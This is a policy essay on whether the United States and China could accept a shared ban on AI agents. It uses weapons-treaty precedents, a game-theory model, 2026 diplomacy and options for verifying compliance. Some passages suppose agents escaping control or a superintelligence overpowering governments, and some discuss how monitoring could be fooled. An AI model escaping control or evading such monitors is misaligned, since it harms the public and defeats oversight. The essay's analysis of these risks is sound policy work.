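| Condition | Biological weapons, 1969 | Chemical weapons, 1969 | Chemical weapons, 1989–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Yes, in almost every agency's view | No, because of the Soviet threat in Europe | Increasingly, as the Cold War ended |
| Other weapons to deter with | Yes | Yes | Yes |
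| A working taboo | Yes | Yes, with disputes over tear gas | Yes, though Iraq had broken it |
| Industry consent | Hardly needed | Hardly needed | Needed and obtained |
| A trade penalty for staying out | None | None | Yes |
| American decision | Gave them up | Kept them | Gave them up |

The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological weapons, when it kept chemical weapons in 1969, and when it later gave those up too. Nuclear weapons therefore cannot by themselves explain the different decisions, though they may have been necessary for giving up the other two. A trade penalty cannot be necessary, since the biological ban had none. Industry consent matters once a treaty requires factory inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Low military value best matches the outcomes. But three decisions by one government are too few to prove much, and the end of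 the Cold War changed several things at once.

The Soviet record fits this pattern less well. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme, so its signature is not evidence that Soviet leaders considered biological weapons useless.

### Did the powers give up only what they no longer needed?

Sceptics of disarmament argue that great powers ban weapons after losing interest in them. For biological weapons, the National Security Council paper comes close to an admission of this. There is also support in the case of chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms* that, before Bush made his offer to the United Nations, Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to destroy its ageing poison gas by 1997.

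But the Pentagon planned to replace the old gas with binary weapons, whose separate components are safer to store. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, said that a full binary programme would leave the United States with far more than the 20% it proposed to keep. So the United States gave up a planned modern arsenal as well as an obsolete one. It could have destroyed the old stocks alone without a treaty.

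The sceptics' claim that the weapons were "no longer needed" also doesn't explain why the need disappeared. Zanders and French note that in the late 1980s Western governments were gravely concerned about the Soviet stockpile of 40,000 tonnes. Ten years later the stockpile was still there and just as toxic, but relations between the two sides had changed, and few planners saw it as a direct threat to the West. A weapon can lose its value through politics as well as through technical obsolescence, which makes the sceptics' account less gloomy than it sounds. It also means that good relations between the main holders may have to come before the treaty.

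A different explanation is that great powers want to keep cheap weapons away from weaker states. In 1969 the National Security Council staff noted that biological weapons were inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued at the time that the United States had a strong interest in not encouraging others to acquire them. A country with a huge nuclear arsenal gains little from biological weapons but could lose a good deal if dozens of other states had them. On this account, a great power would give up even an effective weapon if it would help the country's rivals more than the country itself. For biological weapons, both explanations are probably true.

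The taboo is harder to assess, since governments like to give moral reasons in public. The 1969 paper is better evidence than public statements because it was secret. It lists "political costs" against every option for keeping biological weapons, and calls those of a policy of using lethal chemicals first "prohibitively great". Thakur and Haru add that governments have run their chemical and biological programmes in secret, which suggests that these weapons bring no prestige.

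Still, the taboo alone did not decide the matter. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 condemned the use of both kinds of weapon, yet Nixon kept chemical weapons. He also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were then using in Vietnam. The taboo seems to have been another reason to give up a weapon, strong enough to be decisive when the weapon was of little use but not when generals wanted it.

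### Bans made without the great powers

Smaller states have sometimes negotiated weapons bans on their own. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) examines three treaties made this way: the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. The states behind them had lost patience with forums that require consensus, such as the one where Russia has stalled the talks on autonomous weapons. They set up independent conferences for the first two treaties and used the UN General Assembly for the third.

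Human Rights Watch attributes the success of these treaties to a common purpose, majority voting, firm deadlines and wide participation. That fairly describes how to produce a strong text quickly, but the negotiators found a common purpose partly because the main holders of the weapons stayed away or could not block agreement. Such an absence would not help a treaty meant to bind the enforcers.

China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined the mine or cluster munition treaties, but both treaties still had considerable effects. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. For several years, the United States had a policy of using anti-personnel mines only to defend South Korea. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016. But these effects on outsiders did not last through a major war. The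 United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024.

Lithuania then withdrew from the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five countries border Russia, and their governments said they could not go without mines while Russia threatened them. Zanders and French had explained in 1999 that the more states join a ban, the greater the regional advantage for a state that stays out or breaks away, because more of its neighbours have disarmed. This matters little to a party far from any such state, but it can put a party next door at a serious disadvantage.

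The nuclear ban has had less effect on the weapons it prohibits. It entered into force in January 2021 and had 73 parties in February 2025, according to the United Nations in *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third Meeting*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty does give its parties some practical duties, even though they have no nuclear weapons. They must help people harmed by the use or testing of these weapons and clean up contaminated land under their control.

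The nuclear weapons ban treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Delegates aimed to agree on a five-year action plan by 4 December. In the opening days, they discussed how to recruit more members, verify nuclear disarmament and help victims, as VietnamPlus reported in *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Nothing they adopted could bind the nuclear-armed states. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February with no successor.

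The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the unequal alternative to a universal ban, was also struggling. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement for the third time in a row. Membership has not led the treaty's five nuclear-armed states to disarm.

### A checklist for drafters

A drafter can ask the following questions about any technology. Those about military value and responding to a cheat deserve more weight than those about trade penalties and industry. Bad answers to the first two have kept great powers out of a ban, while the biological ban was adopted with no trade penalty and little attention to industry. Where possible, the answers should come from military planners and internal papers, since diplomats have reasons to slant theirs.

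1. **Can the ban cover a smaller category?** Nixon could give up germs because officials had separated them from gas. The part that the great powers value least may be ready for a ban long before the rest.
2. **What can a great power do with this technology that it cannot do by other means?** If there is an important military task with no substitute, expect a refusal.
3. **If another state cheats, does the victim need the same technology to respond?** For germs American officials thought not. For gas they disagreed for two decades.
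4. **Have the largest holders already made a deal with each other?** Look for agreed numbers, exchanges of data and trial inspections. General statements of support are much weaker evidence.
5. **Would the technology help weaker rivals more than the great powers?** If so, the great powers have a selfish reason to want a ban, and they are more likely to keep to it.
6. **Does keeping the technology already carry a political cost?** A taboo on using it may not extend to owning it, as with nuclear weapons.
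7. **Can the affected companies carry on with most of their business?** The chemical industry could. An industry whose main product the treaty forbids will probably fight it.
8. **What would a state lose by staying out?** A trade penalty needs members that control most of the supply and an outsider that needs to buy or sell.
9. **Which parties would have to live next to a state outside the ban?** Their governments will be under the most pressure to leave, so the treaty should offer them some other protection from the start.

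## Whether the United States and China would accept the same ban on agents

American officials gave up germ weapons in 1969 because they had found no good use for them. Officials in Washington and Beijing couldn't say the same about AI agents today. By the standards of the 1969 review, agents are closer to nerve gas, which the United States kept. Agents have military uses, the main rival has them too, and officials think they need their own to cope with a rival's. Unlike nerve gas, agents also have a large civilian market.

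### What agents are worth to the two powers

The clearest public evidence of AI's military value comes from software that picks targets. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that relays reporting by The Guardian. The article also reports that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there. If an officer approves every strike, the targeting system is not an AI agent, and a ban on agents would not cover it. But one officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. An army could keep up by adding officers or by no longer requiring approval, and it will be reluctant to promise to keep the requirement if it expects its enemy to drop it first.

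The advantage is easier to see in cyberattacks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the head of the US National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Miotti wants a ban on superintelligence and has chosen an alarming example, and the quotation omits how much access the model had at the start. Still, a great power could refuse a ban simply because its generals believe that a machine can do an important task in hours that would otherwise take weeks.

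Businesses would also lose a good deal, since many large firms are already scaling up their use of agents. Some of the benefits people expect from AI would survive a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed better health care, faster scientific discovery, education and weather forecasting as benefits in a speech reported by WAM (2026). A model can forecast the weather or predict a protein's shape without acting on its own. The losses would mainly be in work that companies have handed to agents, such as writing and testing software.

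Governments would be especially reluctant to stop using agents for AI research. Miotti complains that the leading companies are already cutting people out of AI development. If agents help build better models faster, a state that gives them up also slows its progress towards every other use of AI, including military ones. The size of that slowdown is uncertain, but a government worried about its rival will probably assume it would be large.

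### Cheats, weaker rivals and companies

Officials in 1969 did not think they needed germs to answer a germ attack. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and the lead American official on relations with China, sees AI differently. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he calls a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. He could be wrong, because ordinary security measures might provide much of the defence, but a government's consent to a ban depends on what its officials believe.

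The selfish reason for giving up biological weapons was that they were cheap enough to make weak states dangerous. AI agents do not yet make weak states dangerous in this way. Guterres said in November that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI, dpa-AFX reports. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to eventually bring superintelligence within reach of terrorists and other small groups. The United States and China would then have a stronger motive to ban it, but the necessary hardware would also be much easier to hide.

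There is no taboo against AI agents in general, and companies advertise them. A narrower taboo may be forming against machines that kill without a human decision. In October 2026, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to A News.

Unlike the chemical companies, an AI company whose main product is an agent would lose most of its business under a ban. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council in September for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These measures are all compatible with selling more agents. Brad Smith, the vice chair of Microsoft, said in November that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of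 safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster, especially in poorer countries.

Trade pressure would be harder to apply than it was for chemicals. The United States already denies China its best AI chips, so it has less left to threaten China with, although it could offer to relax the controls. The most plausible threat against the United States is the loss of foreign customers. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that governments should make market access conditional on the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which fall far short of a ban on agents. By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

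Distance also would not protect countries that joined a ban from those that stayed out, because an agent attacks through computer networks and can reach any country from anywhere.

### A two-state example

Suppose two states must each decide whether to run agents or refrain, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, and the other faces the same choice. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

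| | The other refrains | The other runs agents |
|---|---|---|
| This state refrains | 3 | 0 |
| This state runs agents | *t* | 1 |

The best shared outcome is that both refrain. A state that refrains alone does worst, and *t* is the value of running agents while the other side has none. Let *p* be the probability, in this state's judgment, that the other will refrain. Refraining is then worth 3*p* on average, and running agents is worth *tp* + (1 − *p*). Refraining is at least as good when

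3*p* ≥ *tp* + 1 − *p*, which for *t* up to 3 means *p* ≥ 1/(4 − *t*).

| Value of running agents alone (*t*) | Confidence needed that the other will refrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | One third |
| 2 | One half |
| 2.5 | Two thirds |
| 2.8 | Five sixths |
| 3 | Certainty |
| Above 3 | No level is enough |

When *t* is between 1 and 3, each state would keep the ban if it trusted the other to keep it, and would break it if it expected the other to cheat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare. Above 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gains by running agents whatever the other does, so assurances are useless unless the treaty also changes the payoffs.

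A government's fear of losing control of its own agents lowers *t*. If it alone runs agents, it gets the whole advantage, but its ministries and power grid are also the closest targets for any agent that escapes. Confidence in its lead raises *t*, because a government that expects a lasting advantage from a year without competition will value that year highly.

Both beliefs also change how much a state values the outcome in which everyone runs agents. If fear of escapes cuts that value from 1 to 0.5, a state with *t* at 2 needs 33% confidence that the other will refrain before it refrains too, down from 50%. A state that expects to win an open race may value the same outcome at 2. With *t* at 2.5, it needs 80% confidence, up from 67%.

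The two powers may have different values of *t*. Suppose American officials put theirs at 2.8 and Chinese officials put theirs at 2. The Americans would need to be about 83% sure that China will refrain before doing so themselves, while the Chinese would need to be only 50% sure of the United States. But Chinese officials can work out that the Americans need this much confidence, which is a reason to doubt that the United States will refrain. If that doubt lowers Chinese confidence to 45%, China runs agents too, and both states get 1 instead of 3. Inspections would help by raising confidence and by shortening the time a cheater would be the only one running agents, which lowers *t*.

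The example leaves out repeated dealings between the two governments, as well as the companies and ministries in each country that profit from agents regardless of how the country as a whole fares. It still helps interpret official statements, since most of them are about either *t* or trust.

### What the two governments said in 2026

President Donald Trump's public remarks strongly suggest a high *t*. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, Borenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He also mocked people who warn that AI will kill everyone, so he apparently lacks the fear that would make running agents alone less attractive.

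Four days later, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more and said that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. There is some logic in this, since a common ban on agents takes more from the leader than from the follower. A freeze on new training that let everyone keep running existing models would preserve the American lead, so Washington would probably find it easier to accept and Beijing might reject it.

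Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said in a television interview that the two had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that humans should always take part in military decisions. This rule would put the same duty on both powers, which makes it more interesting than anything Trump said at the UN. But "major" is undefined, and in AsiaOne's report of the interview, Bessent described no treaty text and no way to check compliance. In the same interview he defended the American lead and the restrictions on chip sales to China. Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

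Xi's position sounds more favourable to a ban. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. But a government can say an agent is "under human control" even if it works unsupervised for eight hours, as long as someone can switch it off. Xi's wording is therefore equally consistent with a universal ban and with China running as many agents as it likes.

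On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks. None mentions AI. The nuclear point promises a dialogue on reducing risks and preventing proliferation, which three recognised nuclear powers can easily agree on.

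### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have at least begun to talk regularly about AI. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

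It is unclear whether that round took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where the presidents did discuss AI. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions the presidents' agreement on military AI but no session of the dialogue.

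The incident channel still lacks details that matter for a treaty. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes, public statements also do not settle who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The AI equivalent of the Soviet-American exchange of stockpile data might be for the two militaries to share figures on the agents they run, starting with a few systems that both already admit to having.

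The dispute over chips makes even that harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. An American offer to give up agents would look odd to Beijing while Washington was trying to stop China from getting the hardware for them. George Chen, a consultant, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that it would be easier to build trust on farm trade than on AI or chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

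### Calls from other states

Finland and Norway headed a group of 22 countries that issued a joint declaration in September, insisting that people keep control of AI. Aguirre, who is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, called the declaration part of an inspiring groundswell but asked for tougher measures, including licences for AI companies and a halt to systems that improve themselves. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the General Assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he thought cooperation was the best of the three, which falls well short of asking any country to give up agents.

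On 23 November the UN and Barbados opened the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Guterres called for governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible, independent oversight. He wanted comparable safety assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, but he did not want a one-size-fits-all model. A universal ban would be very close to such a model because it would apply the same rule to every country. Guterres did repeat his support for banning autonomous weapons. Common terms for agents and incidents would also help anyone drafting a wider ban later.

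Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley, the summit's host, said that it was already too late for prevention and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Two days before the summit opened, governments had shown in Geneva that legislating together would be hard.

### The autonomous weapons conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties held their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The conference is the closest current test of whether great powers will accept a common rule on autonomous machines. The main dispute was over weapons that use sensor data to select and attack targets without human input. Some of these weapons are AI agents, while others are too simple to count as agents.

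Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots wanted a protocol within a year that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Early in the week a clear majority of states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. What happened to the plan's wording is recorded by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

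- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what such a protocol was.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was down to negotiating, by consensus, "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
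- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, which gives each of them a veto, and Russia used its veto openly. It held up the agenda on the first day. On the last day it refused to accept the word "negotiate", and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The majority kept weakening the text in the hope of an agreement, and each round of concessions started from the already weakened version.

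Accounts differ on how much the United States is to blame. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats involved in the talks said that Russia acted in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3. In both accounts, Washington would not commit to a binding treaty, which is the point that matters most for a ban on agents. It took this position in the same week that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The American government seems willing to state the principle of human involvement but not to be bound by it.

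Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This is only mildly encouraging, because China risks little by being open when Russia is certain to object, and the talks never got far enough to require China to accept particular limits. The article also lists European and NATO states among the supporters, but names Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among those opposed to a binding law. Perhaps some of them were open to negotiations but wanted a voluntary agreement.

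The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the experts work under the same consensus rule, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

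A treaty between the United States and China could begin without Russia's signature, and the two could bring in others later, so in that respect the prospects for a ban on agents are better than the conference suggests. But the proposed protocol had the support of around 100 countries and would have left office software and most military software alone. If the United States will not accept a binding rule on weapons that choose whom to kill, it is hard to see why it would accept one that also covers its network defences and its largest companies.

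### The case for a ban and the effect of a severe incident

Advocates reply that governments have misjudged their own interests. Miotti argues that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any government's security forces, including those of the country that built it. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing such a system. If he is right, a state that runs such a system in the example above would do no better than one that refrains while its rival runs one. Refraining would then be the right choice at any level of trust, as long as *t* stays below 3.

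The argument is strong if its premise is true, but many governments do not accept the premise, and Trump has ridiculed it. The argument also applies much better to superintelligence than to the agents that companies use today, most of which pose no military threat. This may help anyone drafting a ban, because the United States and China would give up less by banning systems that nobody yet depends on than by banning all agents. Miotti points to unusual allies for such a ban: the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

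Miotti's historical precedent, nuclear non-proliferation, is less helpful. He says that people once doubted it too, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does show that great powers can cooperate on a dangerous technology, but also that they may do so by keeping it for themselves.

A severe incident could change the two countries' interests faster than any argument. The attack on Hugging Face in July had some of this effect. A UN scientific panel warned afterwards that safeguards were "unravelling", and Aguirre asked how many people would have to get hurt before governments stepped in. But the American response to Mythos suggests that alarm may not lead to a shared ban. By Miotti's account, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before release, then used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and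 from Fable 5, a scaled-back version. The first rule chosen by officials who took the danger seriously was one that kept the technology from other countries.

A disaster caused by agents could make a ban easier or harder to agree on, depending on whose agents were responsible. If American agents escaped and shut down hospitals in the United States, the value to Washington of running agents alone might fall from 2.5 to 1.5, which would lower the confidence it needed that China would comply from 67% to 40%. If Chinese agents did the same damage, American officials might conclude that refraining alone was even worse than they had thought. With *t* at 2, lowering the value of refraining alone from 0 to −1 raises the confidence needed from 50% to 67%. Each government would also have a motive to blame the other's agents before anyone had established the facts.

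## Checking that nobody runs forbidden agents

Under a ban on agents, the United States and China would each want proof that the other had stopped running them. Among existing weapons bans, the Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into private factories, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

### Declarations and routine inspections of industry

Inspection under the CWC begins with declarations by each state. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare under Article III any chemical weapons it has and their exact location. It must also declare every chemical weapons plant it has had, and any chemical weapons it has handed over or received, since the start of 1946. The state also makes a separate declaration of civilian chemicals and factories relevant to the treaty, which it renews every year.

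OPCW inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find at the sites. Sites with Schedule 1 chemicals, the most closely watched, also have permanent monitoring instruments. Factories working with Schedule 2 chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice of a visit, and those working with Schedule 3 chemicals get 120 hours. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative. Between April 1997 and June 2014, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

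In 17 years, inspectors reached about two fifths of the declared chemical sites, usually after a warning. This is tolerable for chemicals because a factory cannot move its reactors and pipes in two days, and samples may show traces of what it made. An AI agent disappears when someone stops the program, so a routine visit to a data centre would reveal little about last week's work unless the operator had to keep records it could not alter.

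### Challenge inspections

Any party to the CWC can also demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, whether or not that party has declared it. The detailed rules are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes with the main text. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The accuser sends a request to the Executive Council and the head of the OPCW, naming the site and the suspected breach.
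2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three quarters of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
3. The OPCW notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
4. The accused state must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. In the meantime it records the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors can watch the exits.
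5. Inside, the state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers.
6. The inspectors report, and the Council considers whether the state has broken the treaty.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But as far as outsiders know, no party has requested one in the treaty's 29 years. The OPCW completed a trial run in the United States in August 2001. For years American officials accused Iran of violating the treaty without asking for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after the chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes.

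Governments have reasons not to request inspections. A request may reveal what their spies know, an inspection that finds nothing makes the suspect look innocent, and the accused state can ask for an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that.

A treaty on agents could copy most of this procedure, but not the rule that lets the host log off computers. That rule suits chemical plants, where the computers are incidental, but inspectors would visit a data centre to examine the computers themselves. Five days is also more than enough time to delete a program.

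### The biological treaty and the failed protocol of 2001

The BWC has a small support unit in Geneva but no inspectorate. Its parties exchange annual reports to build confidence, though many send none. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the treaty's meetings, notes that the treaty is often called weak because it lacks an institution and formal verification, but credits it with helping to keep biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may be true, although their low military value probably helped too.

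From 1995 to 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections by negotiating a protocol. It would have required states to declare places such as vaccine plants and high-security laboratories, accept visits to a random selection of them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, which was about 200 pages long. American officials said that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Other governments also had misgivings, some of them about export controls, but only the United States rejected the text outright. Because the negotiations worked by consensus, its rejection was enough to block the protocol. At a review conference that December, American delegates proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference was suspended for a year.

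The two American objections are hard to satisfy together, since inspections intrusive enough to catch a cheat would also expose more secrets. But the objections reflected a real technical problem. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can grow a large quantity of germs from a small sample and destroy them quickly. Inspectors therefore can't weigh the stock and look for a shortfall, as they can with uranium.

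The treaty still has no inspectors a quarter of a century after the protocol failed, but talks have resumed in a weaker form. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, according to CBW Events. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). At its eighth session, in February 2026, delegates discussed draft paragraphs on compliance and verification (CBW Events, *The BWC Working Group*, 2026). They also agreed on a paragraph to enlarge the support unit but left the staff numbers blank, CBW Events reports. The ninth session was in August, according to UNODA, and the tenth is scheduled for 7 to 11 December (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*).

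### Three things to look for

How well the chemical model applies depends on what inspectors are looking for. A large training run, which produces a new AI model, is the easiest to find because it needs many chips working closely together. A large fleet of running agents also needs a data centre, but it may look the same as one serving a permitted chat assistant. A few agents can run on a small server that would fit in a cupboard.

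The ratings below are rough judgments, and assume that the state being inspected might want to cheat.

| Method | Large training run | Large fleet of agents | A few agents on a small server | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and sales records | Good | Finds the chips only | Poor | Feasible now, but needs new law |
| Satellites and power data | Good | Finds the building only | None | In use for other purposes |
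| Monitors inside data centres | Good | Fair | None | Equipment exists, methods untested |
| Meters built into chips | Good in theory | Limits total volume only | Limits total volume only | Years of development |
| Inspection of workloads | Good | Fair, at a cost in privacy | Only after someone finds the server | Early research |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Good | Good | Sometimes | Long established |

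### Registers and monitored data centres

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI gives every party 120 days to register each group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the party must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires two weeks' notice. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so a party can't hide working chips by reporting them broken. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar global registry, along with identity checks on buyers and custody records that follow each chip from the factory.

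New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 separate groups of 16, which could all be missing from the register.

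How easily an undeclared data centre can be found depends mostly on its size. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips from their buildings, heat and power lines. At 1,000 chips the chances are unclear, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. They also suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power to large data centres, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

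Once inspectors know where a data centre is, the draft allows them to be stationed there and to use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If they still can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. The IAEA already uses similar equipment at nuclear facilities, where it runs over 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place.

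Monitoring has to be continuous, because someone with a big data centre can break the rules very quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, and 10,000 in little more than a day. Yearly inspections like those in the chemical industry would miss such a run.

### Checks on what the chips are doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. The most mature are the records of chip-hours, power and network use that cloud companies already keep for billing. These work when the company cooperates, but they don't cover a government's own machines.

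Software can also sort workloads by their patterns of power and network use. In the research Ansari reviews, classifiers picked out AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if 10 of every 10,000 jobs are forbidden, and the software misclassifies 5% of both forbidden and legal jobs, it will flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 500 legal ones. Inspectors would then have to examine more than 50 jobs to find each violation. No one has systematically tested the classifiers against operators trying to fool them.

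Meters inside the chips would be harder to evade. One design scatters 10,000 security blocks across a chip, and each block allows a fixed amount of computation before it needs a new licence. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a guard processor and the AI chip in a sealed case, which protects the guard better but leaves a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but engineers built these for debugging, and software can access them.

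None of these meters is ready for use in a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them. On that estimate, if work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting old chips could take only one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.

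Ansari argues that governments only need chips that show when someone has tampered with them, as a broken seal does for a nuclear inspector, rather than chips that are tamper-proof. This is a sensible standard for registered chips that inspectors visit, but it doesn't help with chips whose location they don't know.

Meters are of limited use in enforcing a ban on agents because they count operations, and a model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is answering a person or controlling an agent. A meter could reveal a training run or cap total computation, but it couldn't distinguish an agent from a chat assistant.

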